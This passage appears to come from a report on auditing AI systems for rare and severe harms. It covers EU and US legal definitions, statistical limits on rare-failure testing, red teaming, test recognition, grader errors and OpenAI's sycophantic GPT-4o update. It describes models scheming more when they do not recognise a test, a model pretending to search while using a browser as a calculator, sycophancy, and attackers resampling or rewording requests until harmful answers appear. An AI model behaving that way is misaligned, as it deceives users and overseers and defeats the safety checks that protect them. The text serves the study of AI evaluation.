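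A tool that ranks CVs is high-risk under these rules because Annex III includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool scores candidates and produces a "top 5", which recruiters can overrule. The tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a main input to the decision, and it might rank women or people with disabilities lower. A tool that only files CVs in a searchable database is exempt, as is one that schedules interviews. A tool that helps applicants improve their own CVs falls outside the list because the employer doesn't control it.

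Whether the example assistant counts as high-risk depends heavily on how its developer describes it. Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system is high-risk if the developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the uses on the list. The European Commission adds that excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's examples or marketing promote them. For example, a ban on employers using the assistant to rank applicants would not be enough if an advertisement showed a manager doing so.

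If the developer properly excludes recruitment and an employer uses the assistant for it anyway, the employer may take on the developer's legal duties for that use. This seems a fair way to assign responsibility, but the assistant might still rank just as many applicants. An examiner concerned with harm should therefore look at how people use the system as well as what the developer says it is for.

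Even a high-risk label wouldn't identify the assistant's worst harms. The high-risk list includes neither pathogens nor self-harm, though the Act's separate rules on systemic risk address catastrophic misuse. The list also treats a CV-ranking tool as high-risk whether it ranks 200 people a year or 20 million. It is therefore useful as a minimum set of uses to examine, but it can't replace a ranking by severity and exposure.

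### How the EU's list can change

The Commission can add a use to the list if it falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. Under Article 7 of the Act, it must consider factors such as how widely people use the system, how sensitive the data are, how easily a person can override the system and whether it has already caused harm. An examiner would consider much the same factors when scoring severity and exposure. But the Act sets no numerical threshold, and if the list already includes a fairly mild use, someone could argue that a new use need only be as risky as that one.

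The list is also slow to change. For its first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission searched databases of AI incidents and consulted governments. Many governments saw no need for changes yet, mainly because the high-risk rules hadn't started to apply. The Commission doesn't have to review the eight areas themselves until August 2028. Emotional dependence on chatbots doesn't obviously fit any of them, so adding it would probably require new legislation.

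The rules for uses on the list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the start date for the rules on AI in regulated products. The amendment doesn't change the exemption or the profiling exception, though developers who claim the exemption now have to register less information. A system already on sale when the rules start to apply is generally covered only once its design changes significantly. The example assistant will probably be covered before long if its developer replaces the underlying model every few months.

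The guidelines are late too. The Act required them by February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft in May. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The US definition of high-impact AI

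The main US federal equivalent covers only the government's own use of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced the previous administration's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with a single category, "high-impact". Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect", as quoted by the law firm Wiley in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. These include decisions about civil rights, privacy, education, housing, credit and employment, according to ML Strategies (2025).

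"Principal basis" is a higher bar than the EU's test of whether a system materially influences a decision. Suppose a federal agency uses a tool to rank job applicants and interviews only the top ten. The ranking decides who gets an interview, so the tool is clearly high-impact. If staff read every application and use the ranking only to break ties, the tool might not be high-impact. The EU would probably treat it as high-risk in both cases, since it evaluates candidates and profiles them. A private American employer could use the same tool without falling under the memorandum.

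The American approach handles chatbots better in one respect, because it classifies each use separately. Since agencies couldn't report every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI individually, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let them certify these uses in bulk but required a separate report for any high-impact use. An agency whose staff draft emails with the example assistant could therefore include that use in its bulk certificate, but would have to report separately if it also relied on the assistant to choose whom to hire.

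| Filter | CV-ranking tool | Example assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk, even if recruiters can overrule it | High-risk unless the developer consistently excludes the listed uses |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact if a federal agency makes the ranking a principal basis for hiring | Depends on what each agency does with it |
| The four steps above | Ranked by the number of applicants and the harm to each | Pathogens and self-harm kept for severity; other uses ranked |

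An AI auditor could combine these approaches by classifying uses separately, as OMB does, and applying the EU's broader test of influence. But both legal filters focus on decisions about individuals, so they would miss a billion slightly wrong answers that involve no such decision.

### Which developers to audit

Before anyone examines a system's behaviours, a regulator or insurer has to decide which developers need an audit. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. This definition has the advantage of measuring what systems can do. Regulators more often use computing power, revenue or spending, which are easier to check and let a company predict whether the rules will apply to it.

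Such stand-ins can go out of date. Early rules counted the computing power that developers used in pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Developers have since improved their models in other ways, such as training them through trial and error or giving them more computing power to work through each answer. A model can therefore become much more dangerous without any increase in pre-training. California's SB 53 partly avoids this problem. Its threshold of 10^26 operations includes later training, but not the computing power a model uses when answering. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so a small company with a dangerous model could escape them.

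The one-year rule is also flawed, because its coverage depends on how fast the field moves. Suppose the best system scores 80 on a test today. If the best score a year ago was 78, the rule covers only systems that score at least 78, but if the best score was 40, it covers every system that scores at least 40. The rule could also miss a specialised model that is excellent at designing viruses but poor at everything else. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular dangers and requiring an audit if a developer exceeds any of them.

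Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is an unnecessary or excessive audit, and a false negative is a dangerous developer that gets too little scrutiny or none. In an invented example, ten of a hundred developers are dangerous. A strict threshold picks out eight of the dangerous developers and 12 of the others, while a looser one picks out nine of the dangerous developers and 40 of the others.

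The looser threshold requires 29 more audits to reach one additional dangerous developer. The most basic frontier audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, so these would cost $8.7 million to $17.4 million in total. If that developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. An audit that led it to halve the risk would prevent 50 expected deaths a year, at a cost of up to about $350,000 per death. US regulators often accept costs of several million dollars to prevent one death, so the looser threshold looks like good value.

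The calculation assumes that the audits are good. Brundage and colleagues warn that a threshold that creates too much demand could encourage auditors to produce many poor audits, and a careless audit might not reduce the risk at all. Small start-ups that can't afford an audit might also abandon useful products. One remedy is to set the threshold low but let regulators with technical knowledge grant quick exemptions. For rare but severe harms, that seems better than a high threshold, since nobody would examine the developers who fall below it.

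### Uses nobody listed

A harmful use that is missing from the examiner's list will go undetected in all four steps. Financial auditors have the same problem with bills that a company never recorded, because no sample from the ledger can include them. They therefore start from outside the ledger, for example by checking whether any payments the company made in the weeks after the end of the year were for earlier bills.

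For an AI system, the equivalent is to start from what people do with it. Reading users' conversations would invade their privacy, but developers can study the conversations in ways that reveal much less. Anthropic described one such system, called Clio, in 2024. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Analysts see the groups but not the conversations, and the system drops any group so small that its description might identify someone.

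An examiner could compare these groups with the list and look closely at whatever doesn't match. If 3% of the example assistant's conversations matched nothing on the list, that would be about 1.6 billion a year. Some might be harmless, but in others people might be asking whether to stop taking their medication.

This method is much better at finding cumulative harms than tail harms. If the system drops every group of conversations that involves fewer than 1,000 users, it will never show the twenty teams a year that try to make a pathogen with the assistant's help. Those people may also disguise what they are doing. To find rare and severe misuse, developers need automated filters that search for specific warning signs, and someone must again have thought of the danger beforehand. Usage analysis is also impossible when people run a downloaded model on their own computers, because the developer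 never sees the conversations.

Complaints and incident reports can reveal other missing uses, but only after someone has noticed the harm. An examiner should therefore reserve some time to test items chosen at random. Suppose the list contains 200 items that ranked too low for a test, and the examiner picks ten of them at random each year. Each item has a 5% chance of being tested in any year and about a 40% chance of being tested at least once in ten years. The developer can't safely neglect any of them, provided it doesn't learn the selection in advance.

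Picking from the list can't uncover a use that isn't on it, so part of the reserved time should go to a random sample of the conversations that matched nothing on the list, with personal details removed. The size of the reserve is a judgment, but a tenth of the examiner's time would be a reasonable start, and the examiner can adjust it based on the results. If randomly chosen items have serious problems about as often as the highly ranked ones, the examiner should rely less on the ranking.

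## Testing for events too rare to see in a sample

The obvious way to test for a failure is to run the system many times and count how often it occurs. If the failure is rare, the count will usually be zero even though the failure can happen. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) asked an AI model to write a program that compares two secret codes. The model fails if the program's running time could leak information about the codes. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures, and the researchers needed a few hundred thousand to measure the rate.

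### The rule of three

A clean sample does set an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The examiner looks for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At any higher rate, at least one failure would appear more than 95% of the time, so an examiner who sees none can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence.

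Two thousand runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1 in 670 at 95% confidence, but they can hardly distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a billion. For a sample of *n* runs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 3/*n* with no failures to 4.7/*n* with one and 6.3/*n* with two.

Financial auditors use the same number in monetary unit sampling. The auditor treats each unit of currency in a balance as a separate item and checks the invoices that contain the selected units. An auditor who expects no errors and wants 95% confidence calculates the sample size by multiplying the balance by 3.0 and dividing by the error they can tolerate. If customers owe the example company 5 million and the auditor can tolerate an error of 375,000, the sample is 40 items, one for every 125,000. The sample will always include any invoice for 125,000 or more.

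An AI examiner can use the same formula but can't tell in advance which conversations will lead to severe harm, whereas the auditor can see which invoices are large before checking them. Forty tests are also enough only because the auditor tolerates an error of 7.5% of the balance.

Small samples can detect failures in AI too when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question staff at AI companies to check that they understand the largely AI-written work they approve. If staff would fail 25% of these audits, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75^17 is less than 0.01. If they would fail 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when one team produces much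 of the work.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that many uses need a system to work 99.999% of the time instead of 99.9%, and that measuring failure rates this low takes a prohibitive number of runs.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures a year at that rate in the example assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 52 million |
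| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 520,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 5,200 |
| 1.9 in 10 billion | 16 billion | 10 |

### Ten failures in 52 billion conversations

The last row of the table applies if people will tolerate at most ten life-threatening failures a year from the example assistant, such as discouraging a user who has taken an overdose from calling an ambulance. Ten failures in 52 billion conversations is about 1.92 in 10 billion, and 3 divided by that rate is about 15.6 billion tests, or nearly 16 weeks of the assistant's entire traffic. If the tests ran at the rate of normal traffic, a developer that replaces its model every three months would retire each version before finishing the test. If each test cost one cent to run and grade, the total would be about $156 million.

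A fairly safe system would also probably fail the test. If its true rate were five failures a year, which is half the limit, 16 billion tests would contain 1.5 failures on average, and the chance of seeing none would be only 22%. Even at one failure a year, the system would pass only about three-quarters of the time.

The examiner can greatly reduce the number of tests needed by using stratified testing, which divides conversations into groups and tests the riskier groups more heavily. Suppose that all the life-threatening failures happen in the 0.1% of conversations in which a user is in crisis. There are 52 million of these conversations a year, so the tolerable failure rate among them is ten in 52 million, or about 1.9 in 10 million. The examiner would then need about 16 million tests without a failure, which would cost about $156,000.

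This thousandfold saving depends on several assumptions:

- No life-threatening failures happen outside the group. The 16 million tests provide no evidence of this, and showing by random sampling that fewer than ten a year happen elsewhere would take about 16 billion tests again.
- The examiner can recognise a crisis. Someone may ask how much of a medicine is dangerous without mentioning that they have already taken it. The assistant may not recognise that crisis either, so the conversations missing from the group could be the ones most likely to go wrong.
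- The test conversations resemble real ones and are independent. If the examiner produces 16 million tests by rewording 1,000 real conversations, and all versions of a conversation pass or fail together, the sample is really 1,000 and the upper limit is 0.3%.

The first assumption, that nothing life-threatening happens outside the tested groups, is the hardest to defend. An examiner can make it more plausible by adding other groups, such as conversations about chest pain or drug doses, and each new group takes far less work than testing everything. But the examiner has to justify the assumption for the remaining conversations from knowledge of how people use the assistant, since the sample is too small to show it.

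### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Examiners learn more from a test if they record how close each query came to producing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) relied on the fact that a language model's replies to the same query vary, so each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the harmful behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest probability in a sample tends to rise in a regular way as the sample grows.

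The researchers measured this probability for each query in a small test set, fitted a line to the ten highest values and extrapolated from it. Suppose, as an invented example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^−4. This tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, so the worst query in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

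Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their method, which fitted a curve to the worst ten queries, underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

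These results are useful, but most of the experiments measured the chance of one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, so the same instructions in different words didn't count. The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. From 100,000 test queries, that would reach 100 million, which the example assistant handles in about 17 hours. They expect the method to work at larger scales because the line only has to extend a little further on a logarithmic chart. They may be right, but this is hard to check because it would require the enormous test that the method is supposed to replace.

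*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows mathematically that the method usually overestimates the danger, which is the safer mistake. It underestimates the danger when the test set misses a rare type of query that is much more dangerous than the rest. If one query in 10,000 is of this type, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. The method can't account for these because it fits its line only to the queries in the test set.

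Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their failures are easier to forecast. Their early attempts often made models more predictable by making them worse, so they blocked any training step that would increase a risk. The revised method worked in two small experiments, one of which involved a language model keeping a password secret. To use it, a developer would first need examples of the rare type of query to train on.

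### Making rare failures common

Another approach, importance sampling, is to change the system so that it fails more often, measure the failures, and correct for the change. Suppose a harmful reply has a 1 in a million chance from the original model and a 1 in 1,000 chance from an altered one. In 10,000 runs, the altered model will produce that reply about ten times. The examiner counts each as a thousandth of a failure, because the original model is a thousand times less likely to produce it. The total is about 0.01 failures in 10,000 runs, or 1 in a million, which matches the original model's rate.

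Researchers have made rare outputs more likely by altering different parts of the process. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, changed the inputs, choosing words that made a particular output more likely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept the query fixed and pushed the model's internal activity toward harmful replies. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it produced the rare event more often.

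Reichherzer and colleagues compared a model before and after safety training, then reversed the change and kept going in that direction until failures were common. They measured the failure rate there and extrapolated back to the original model. Pernice and Aranguri had used a similar method with a less safe version of a model in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, but they had to count failures at several points, while Reichherzer and colleagues need only one.

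| What the researchers altered | Models | Rarest events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Tiny models with one to four layers | 1 in a billion | More accurate than ordinary sampling with the same 65,536 runs |
| Internal activity | Small open models | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Weights | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | 1 in a billion | Over 800 times as efficient, on average, for the easiest events to verify below 1 in 10 million |
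| Safety training, in reverse | Versions of an 8-billion-parameter model | About 1 in 100,000 | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |

The two methods that reached 1 in a billion did so on small models and events that a computer can easily check, such as whether a certain word appears. Life-threatening advice can take many forms, and if the altered model rarely produces some of them, the estimate will usually be too low and the examiner may not know. Even for small models and easily checked events, the estimates by Yang and colleagues had a typical 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. An estimate with that much error could still show that a rate is a thousand times too high, but not that it is just inside a limit.

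Most of these methods also require the model's weights or its probabilities for every possible next word, so an outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation. But such access seems a reasonable condition of a serious audit.

Wu and Hilton tried a second approach that doesn't require finding any failures. They recorded a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and recombined the parts as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 records into over 4 billion artificial combinations, and the examiner counts how many would produce the rare output. The method was less accurate than importance sampling in their experiments. One source of error, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), is that the method ensures the two parts are uncorrelated but not that they are independent.

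The approach is still worth pursuing because some failures may be practically impossible to find. For example, a model could behave badly only when its input contains a secret code that nobody can guess. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, so methods that depend on finding a failure can never provide confidence that a model won't behave catastrophically.

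### Searching for failures

Examiners can also try to make the system fail, which AI companies call red teaming. This is often the quickest way to find a severe failure, and it reveals exactly what went wrong. But finding a failure doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter it. An examiner might spend a week finding a failure triggered by a strange sequence of symbols that no user would ever type. Finding no failures is only weak evidence that the system is safe, because the examiner may have looked in the wrong place.

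*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for finding failures and estimating their probability without access to the model's weights. The method searches for queries that make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources, then estimates how common such queries are in a specified population. It worked on ten open models and two frontier models, but the estimates varied substantially with the population of queries. A model's failure probability therefore means little without a description of who is using the model and for what.

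Two teams searching separately could roughly estimate how many failures remain to be found, using a method ecologists developed to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 ways to make the assistant give dangerous advice, the other finds 25, and ten are on both lists. If each team's findings are a random selection, the total is about 20 × 25/10 = 50. The teams have found 35 of these, so about 15 remain. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy failures. If the lists hardly overlap, the examiner has good reason to keep looking.

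A single harmful input found in testing matters more if people would search for it. A bizarre input that produces bad medical advice may never occur in real use, but one that produces usable instructions for making a pathogen is serious however unusual it is, because some people would try to find it.

### Replaying and sampling real use

Ordinary users' past messages are the best material for estimating what such users will encounter. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the last reply, and had an unreleased model write a new one. An AI grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the researchers compared how often each occurred with how often it occurred after release.

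OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its typical estimate of how often a behaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least that much, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for "calculator hacking", in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they consider fixable. Assuming that the new model would behave like the old one was about as accurate overall, but less accurate when behaviour changed a lot.

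OpenAI says replaying conversations can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In the example assistant, a failure at that rate would happen at least 260,000 times a year, assuming only one message per conversation. Williams and colleagues add that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The example assistant would have 5,200 such failures a year. Replaying conversations therefore works well for detecting cumulative harms but not tail harms.

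An outside examiner can do something similar with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is surprisingly good for old conversations, but they came from ChatGPT users and might work less well for other companies' models.

After release, the examiner can sample live conversations. A random sample of 3,000 can reveal a fault that occurs in one conversation in a hundred, such as a plausible but wrong answer. To find rarer faults, the examiner can first filter for suspicious conversations. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, warn that filtering adds its own errors, so the examiner should also read some of the conversations that the filter did not select. Live sampling can eventually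 cover billions of conversations, but it finds a life-threatening failure only after a user has received the bad advice.

### People who look for the rare failure

A failure rate is an average over some set of conversations, but attackers choose what to ask and can rephrase a request until something works. In one test by Angell and colleagues, a small model called Phi-4 had an estimated 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. When another AI model reworded the question without trying to trick Phi-4, one version raised the chance to 19%.

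Attackers can also send the same request many times. Angell and colleagues tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely reply. When it generated 10,000 varied replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, someone who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

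Under the example assistant's risk budget, the safeguards can fail against only about 1 in 27,000 of the groups trying to cause an epidemic. By the rule of three, confirming that directly would take about 80,000 unsuccessful attacks, each by a team as skilled and persistent as the real ones, and nobody could hire that many teams.

The developer might instead use three safeguards, each of which fails against 1 group in 30. If the failures were independent, all three would fail against 1 group in 27,000, and about 90 unsuccessful attacks on each would be enough to support the claim. But this calculation is too optimistic, because a group that can defeat one safeguard is probably better than average at defeating the others, and one shared fault could disable all three. Evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to help would be more convincing, because it doesn't depend on how many times someone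 asks.

### Models that recognise a test

Sampling also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own conversations into tests and real use. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests, but only about 5% of the records from real use. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of the difference.

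A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one while taking it or change its behaviour, but there is some evidence that models do both. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic that looked for signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity. The signs appeared in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding test and 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour, but in under 1% of real conversations. The paper also cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested.

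A safety claim can be wrong if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In an invented example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that the real rate is below 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often when it doesn't recognise a test, the real rate is 25%. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 5% more precisely.

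The effect on the rule of three can be just as large. Suppose the example assistant recognises 99% of the 16 million crisis tests as tests and always behaves well in them. Only the other 160,000 or so then provide evidence about real use. If none of those shows a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.9 in 100,000, which allows up to 1,000 life-threatening failures a year instead of ten.

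Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend running the same tasks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use, and limiting any safety claim to what the difference in results supports. This works for fairly common behaviour. But a very rare failure will probably not appear in either setting, and the examiner will learn only that both failure rates are below the same limit.

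Models are less likely to recognize a test when it uses replayed conversations. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of these conversations as tests, almost exactly the same share as for real conversations. Tests for weapons knowledge or for attempts to escape human control are harder to disguise, because few real conversations resemble them.

### Graders that make mistakes

Nobody can read 16 million replies, so an AI model has to grade most of them. Even a very good grader might wrongly flag 1 safe reply in 10,000, which would produce about 1,600 false alarms in 16 million crisis tests. If the assistant were failing at exactly the tolerable rate, the same tests would contain about three real failures. An examiner who only counted flags would estimate a failure rate hundreds of times too high.

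People can correct for this by reading every flagged reply, which is practical for 1,600. The unstratified test of 16 billion would produce 1.6 million false alarms, which is another reason to concentrate on the dangerous conversations. Readers disagree and get tired, so at least two should judge each difficult case.

Missed failures are harder to correct because nobody sees them. If the grader misses a random 20% of real failures, the examiner can compensate by running 25% more tests. But the grader may consistently miss one kind of failure, and extra tests would not fix that. For example, it might catch every reply that openly encourages suicide but never notice a wrong dose in otherwise sensible medical advice. Angell and colleagues also warn that a capable, misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades the grader.

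OpenAI's accuracy figures don't rule out grader errors, because Williams and colleagues used the same graders to make their predictions and to measure what happened after release. If a grader missed half of all deceptive replies both times, the forecast would still look accurate. The graders had passed earlier checks, but for some behaviours they also rely on the model's written reasoning, which may reveal less in future models.

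An examiner can estimate how often a grader misses failures by secretly adding known failures to the sample. If the grader catches all of 100 planted failures, then by the rule of three its miss rate for similar failures is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence. Doctors and crisis counsellors should write some of the planted failures, since they know which reasonable-sounding advice is dangerous.

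## Judging findings by their nature as well as their size

An examiner who ranked test findings by the number of cases would put 3,000 misspelled names above a single fake account that a model made to deceive someone. Financial auditors have the same difficulty with small errors in accounts, and the best-known guidance on it is a bulletin that the SEC staff issued in 1999.

The bulletin accepts 5% only as a first step. Some companies and auditors had treated anything under 5% as immaterial except in egregious cases, such as senior managers taking company money. The staff replied that relying only on a percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". They noted that the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting standards, had declined to set general numerical limits in 1980 because the predominant view was that only people with all the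 facts could judge what was material. The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and isn't a rule of the Commission.

### Nine reasons a small error can matter

The staff list nine circumstances that may make a small error material, and add that there are others. The table pairs each one with a possible counterpart in an AI audit. These counterparts are suggestions and don't come from the bulletin or any auditing standard.

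| The small error in the accounts | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Concerns something the company could measure precisely, not an estimate | The developer miscounts the deaths that families have reported to it |
| Hides a change in profit or another trend | The developer reports a steady rate of self-harm conversations when the rate is rising |
| Hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts | The developer hides that a model missed a safety target it had announced |
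| Turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse | Correcting the finding would reverse a decision to release the model |
| Concerns a part of the business that plays a significant role | The fault mainly affects children or people in crisis |
| Affects compliance with regulations | The fault puts the developer in breach of SB 53 or the EU's AI Act |
| Affects compliance with a loan agreement or other contract | The fault breaks a promise to a hospital, such as not to train on patients' messages |
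| Increases managers' pay | A wrong test score earns staff a bonus for launching on time |
| Conceals an unlawful transaction | The developer conceals an unlawful act, such as failing to report a serious incident |

An error that changes a release decision is probably the closest match to an accounting error that turns a loss into a profit. A company that reports a profit of 100,000 when it lost 50,000 has made an error of 150,000. That may be tiny relative to its revenue, but readers will think a failing business is healthy. Similarly, suppose a developer may release a model only if it completes fewer than 20% of the tasks in a test of weapons knowledge. If the developer reports 19% and the true score is 21%, an error of two percentage points allows the release of a model that the rule treats as too dangerous. The same error would matter much less if the developer had reported 5% and the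 true score was 7%.

The concern about hidden trends also carries over well. Suppose the example assistant's rate of self-harm conversations rises from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 per million over three versions, and the developer reports 0.7 each time. The last figure is too low by only 0.2 per million, but readers will think the problem is stable when it has grown by nearly 30%.

The comparison with a part of a business fits children and people in crisis less closely. Investors care about a part of a business because they expect profits from it, whereas a child matters however little the developer earns from children. But in both cases an average can hide a large error in one part. Suppose children have 1% of the assistant's conversations, and a fault occurs only in theirs. If the fault's overall rate is 0.01%, it affects 1% of children's conversations, or 5.2 million a year.

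FASB reasons that readers can tolerate larger errors in estimates than in figures that can be known exactly, so an error that would matter in a company's unpaid bills may be trivial in its forecast of lawsuit costs. Applying this reasoning to AI requires care because the least precise estimates often concern the worst outcomes. An examiner who followed FASB too closely could excuse an estimate of epidemic risk that was ten times too low. It would be safer to demand exact figures for anything the developer can count, such as the number of tests it ran, and to check that it reports how uncertain its estimates are.

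Intent can also be evidence that an error is material, because managers who change a figure on purpose, even by an amount below the threshold, presumably expect readers to care about it. But the staff don't think an error is material just because it is deliberate.

All nine circumstances concern errors in a report. The bulletin doesn't address whether an event could matter to investors for reasons unrelated to money. An AI examiner also has to judge behaviour, which can be alarming even when every published figure is correct. Two recent cases show how far the list helps in judging behaviour.

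### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good when tested separately. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies as an extra reward in training. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

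The standard pre-release tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said this one felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related issues such as emotional reliance. The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

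By Sunday, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

OpenAI gave no figure for how many people the update harmed. The update was significant partly because of ChatGPT's reach, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put at 500 million people a week. If one in a million of them had acted on a harmful suggestion (an invented rate), that would be 500 people. Some of the nine circumstances also apply. OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the update missed the company's own target. OpenAI also realised how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and some of them were probably in distress.

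But none of the nine covers the main flaw in the evidence, which was that the fault itself could improve the score. People often like replies that agree with them, so a more sycophantic model may well get more approval. A larger A/B test would only have measured that approval more precisely. Before relying on a good score, an examiner should ask what score a model with the fault would get. The SEC staff are similarly wary of judging an error by how the share price would react. They think an expected reaction is worth considering but quote FASB's view that by itself it is "too blunt an instrument to be depended on".

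Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its test results over its testers' doubts. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI didn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and if they felt uneasy about every update, their doubts would be little help in spotting a bad one. The AI newsletter Interconnects said that relying on qualitative judgments "feels risky", because it can be very hard to say what is wrong with a strange model.

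But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days, without abandoning it, and written a test for whatever the testers disliked. After withdrawing the update, it began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

OpenAI also changed its rules for blocking a launch. Previously, the safety tests that could block one mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while the company used its tests for deception and hallucination (invented facts) mainly to track progress. It said it would now treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and committed to doing so based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good.

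### Mythos 5 and the fake accounts

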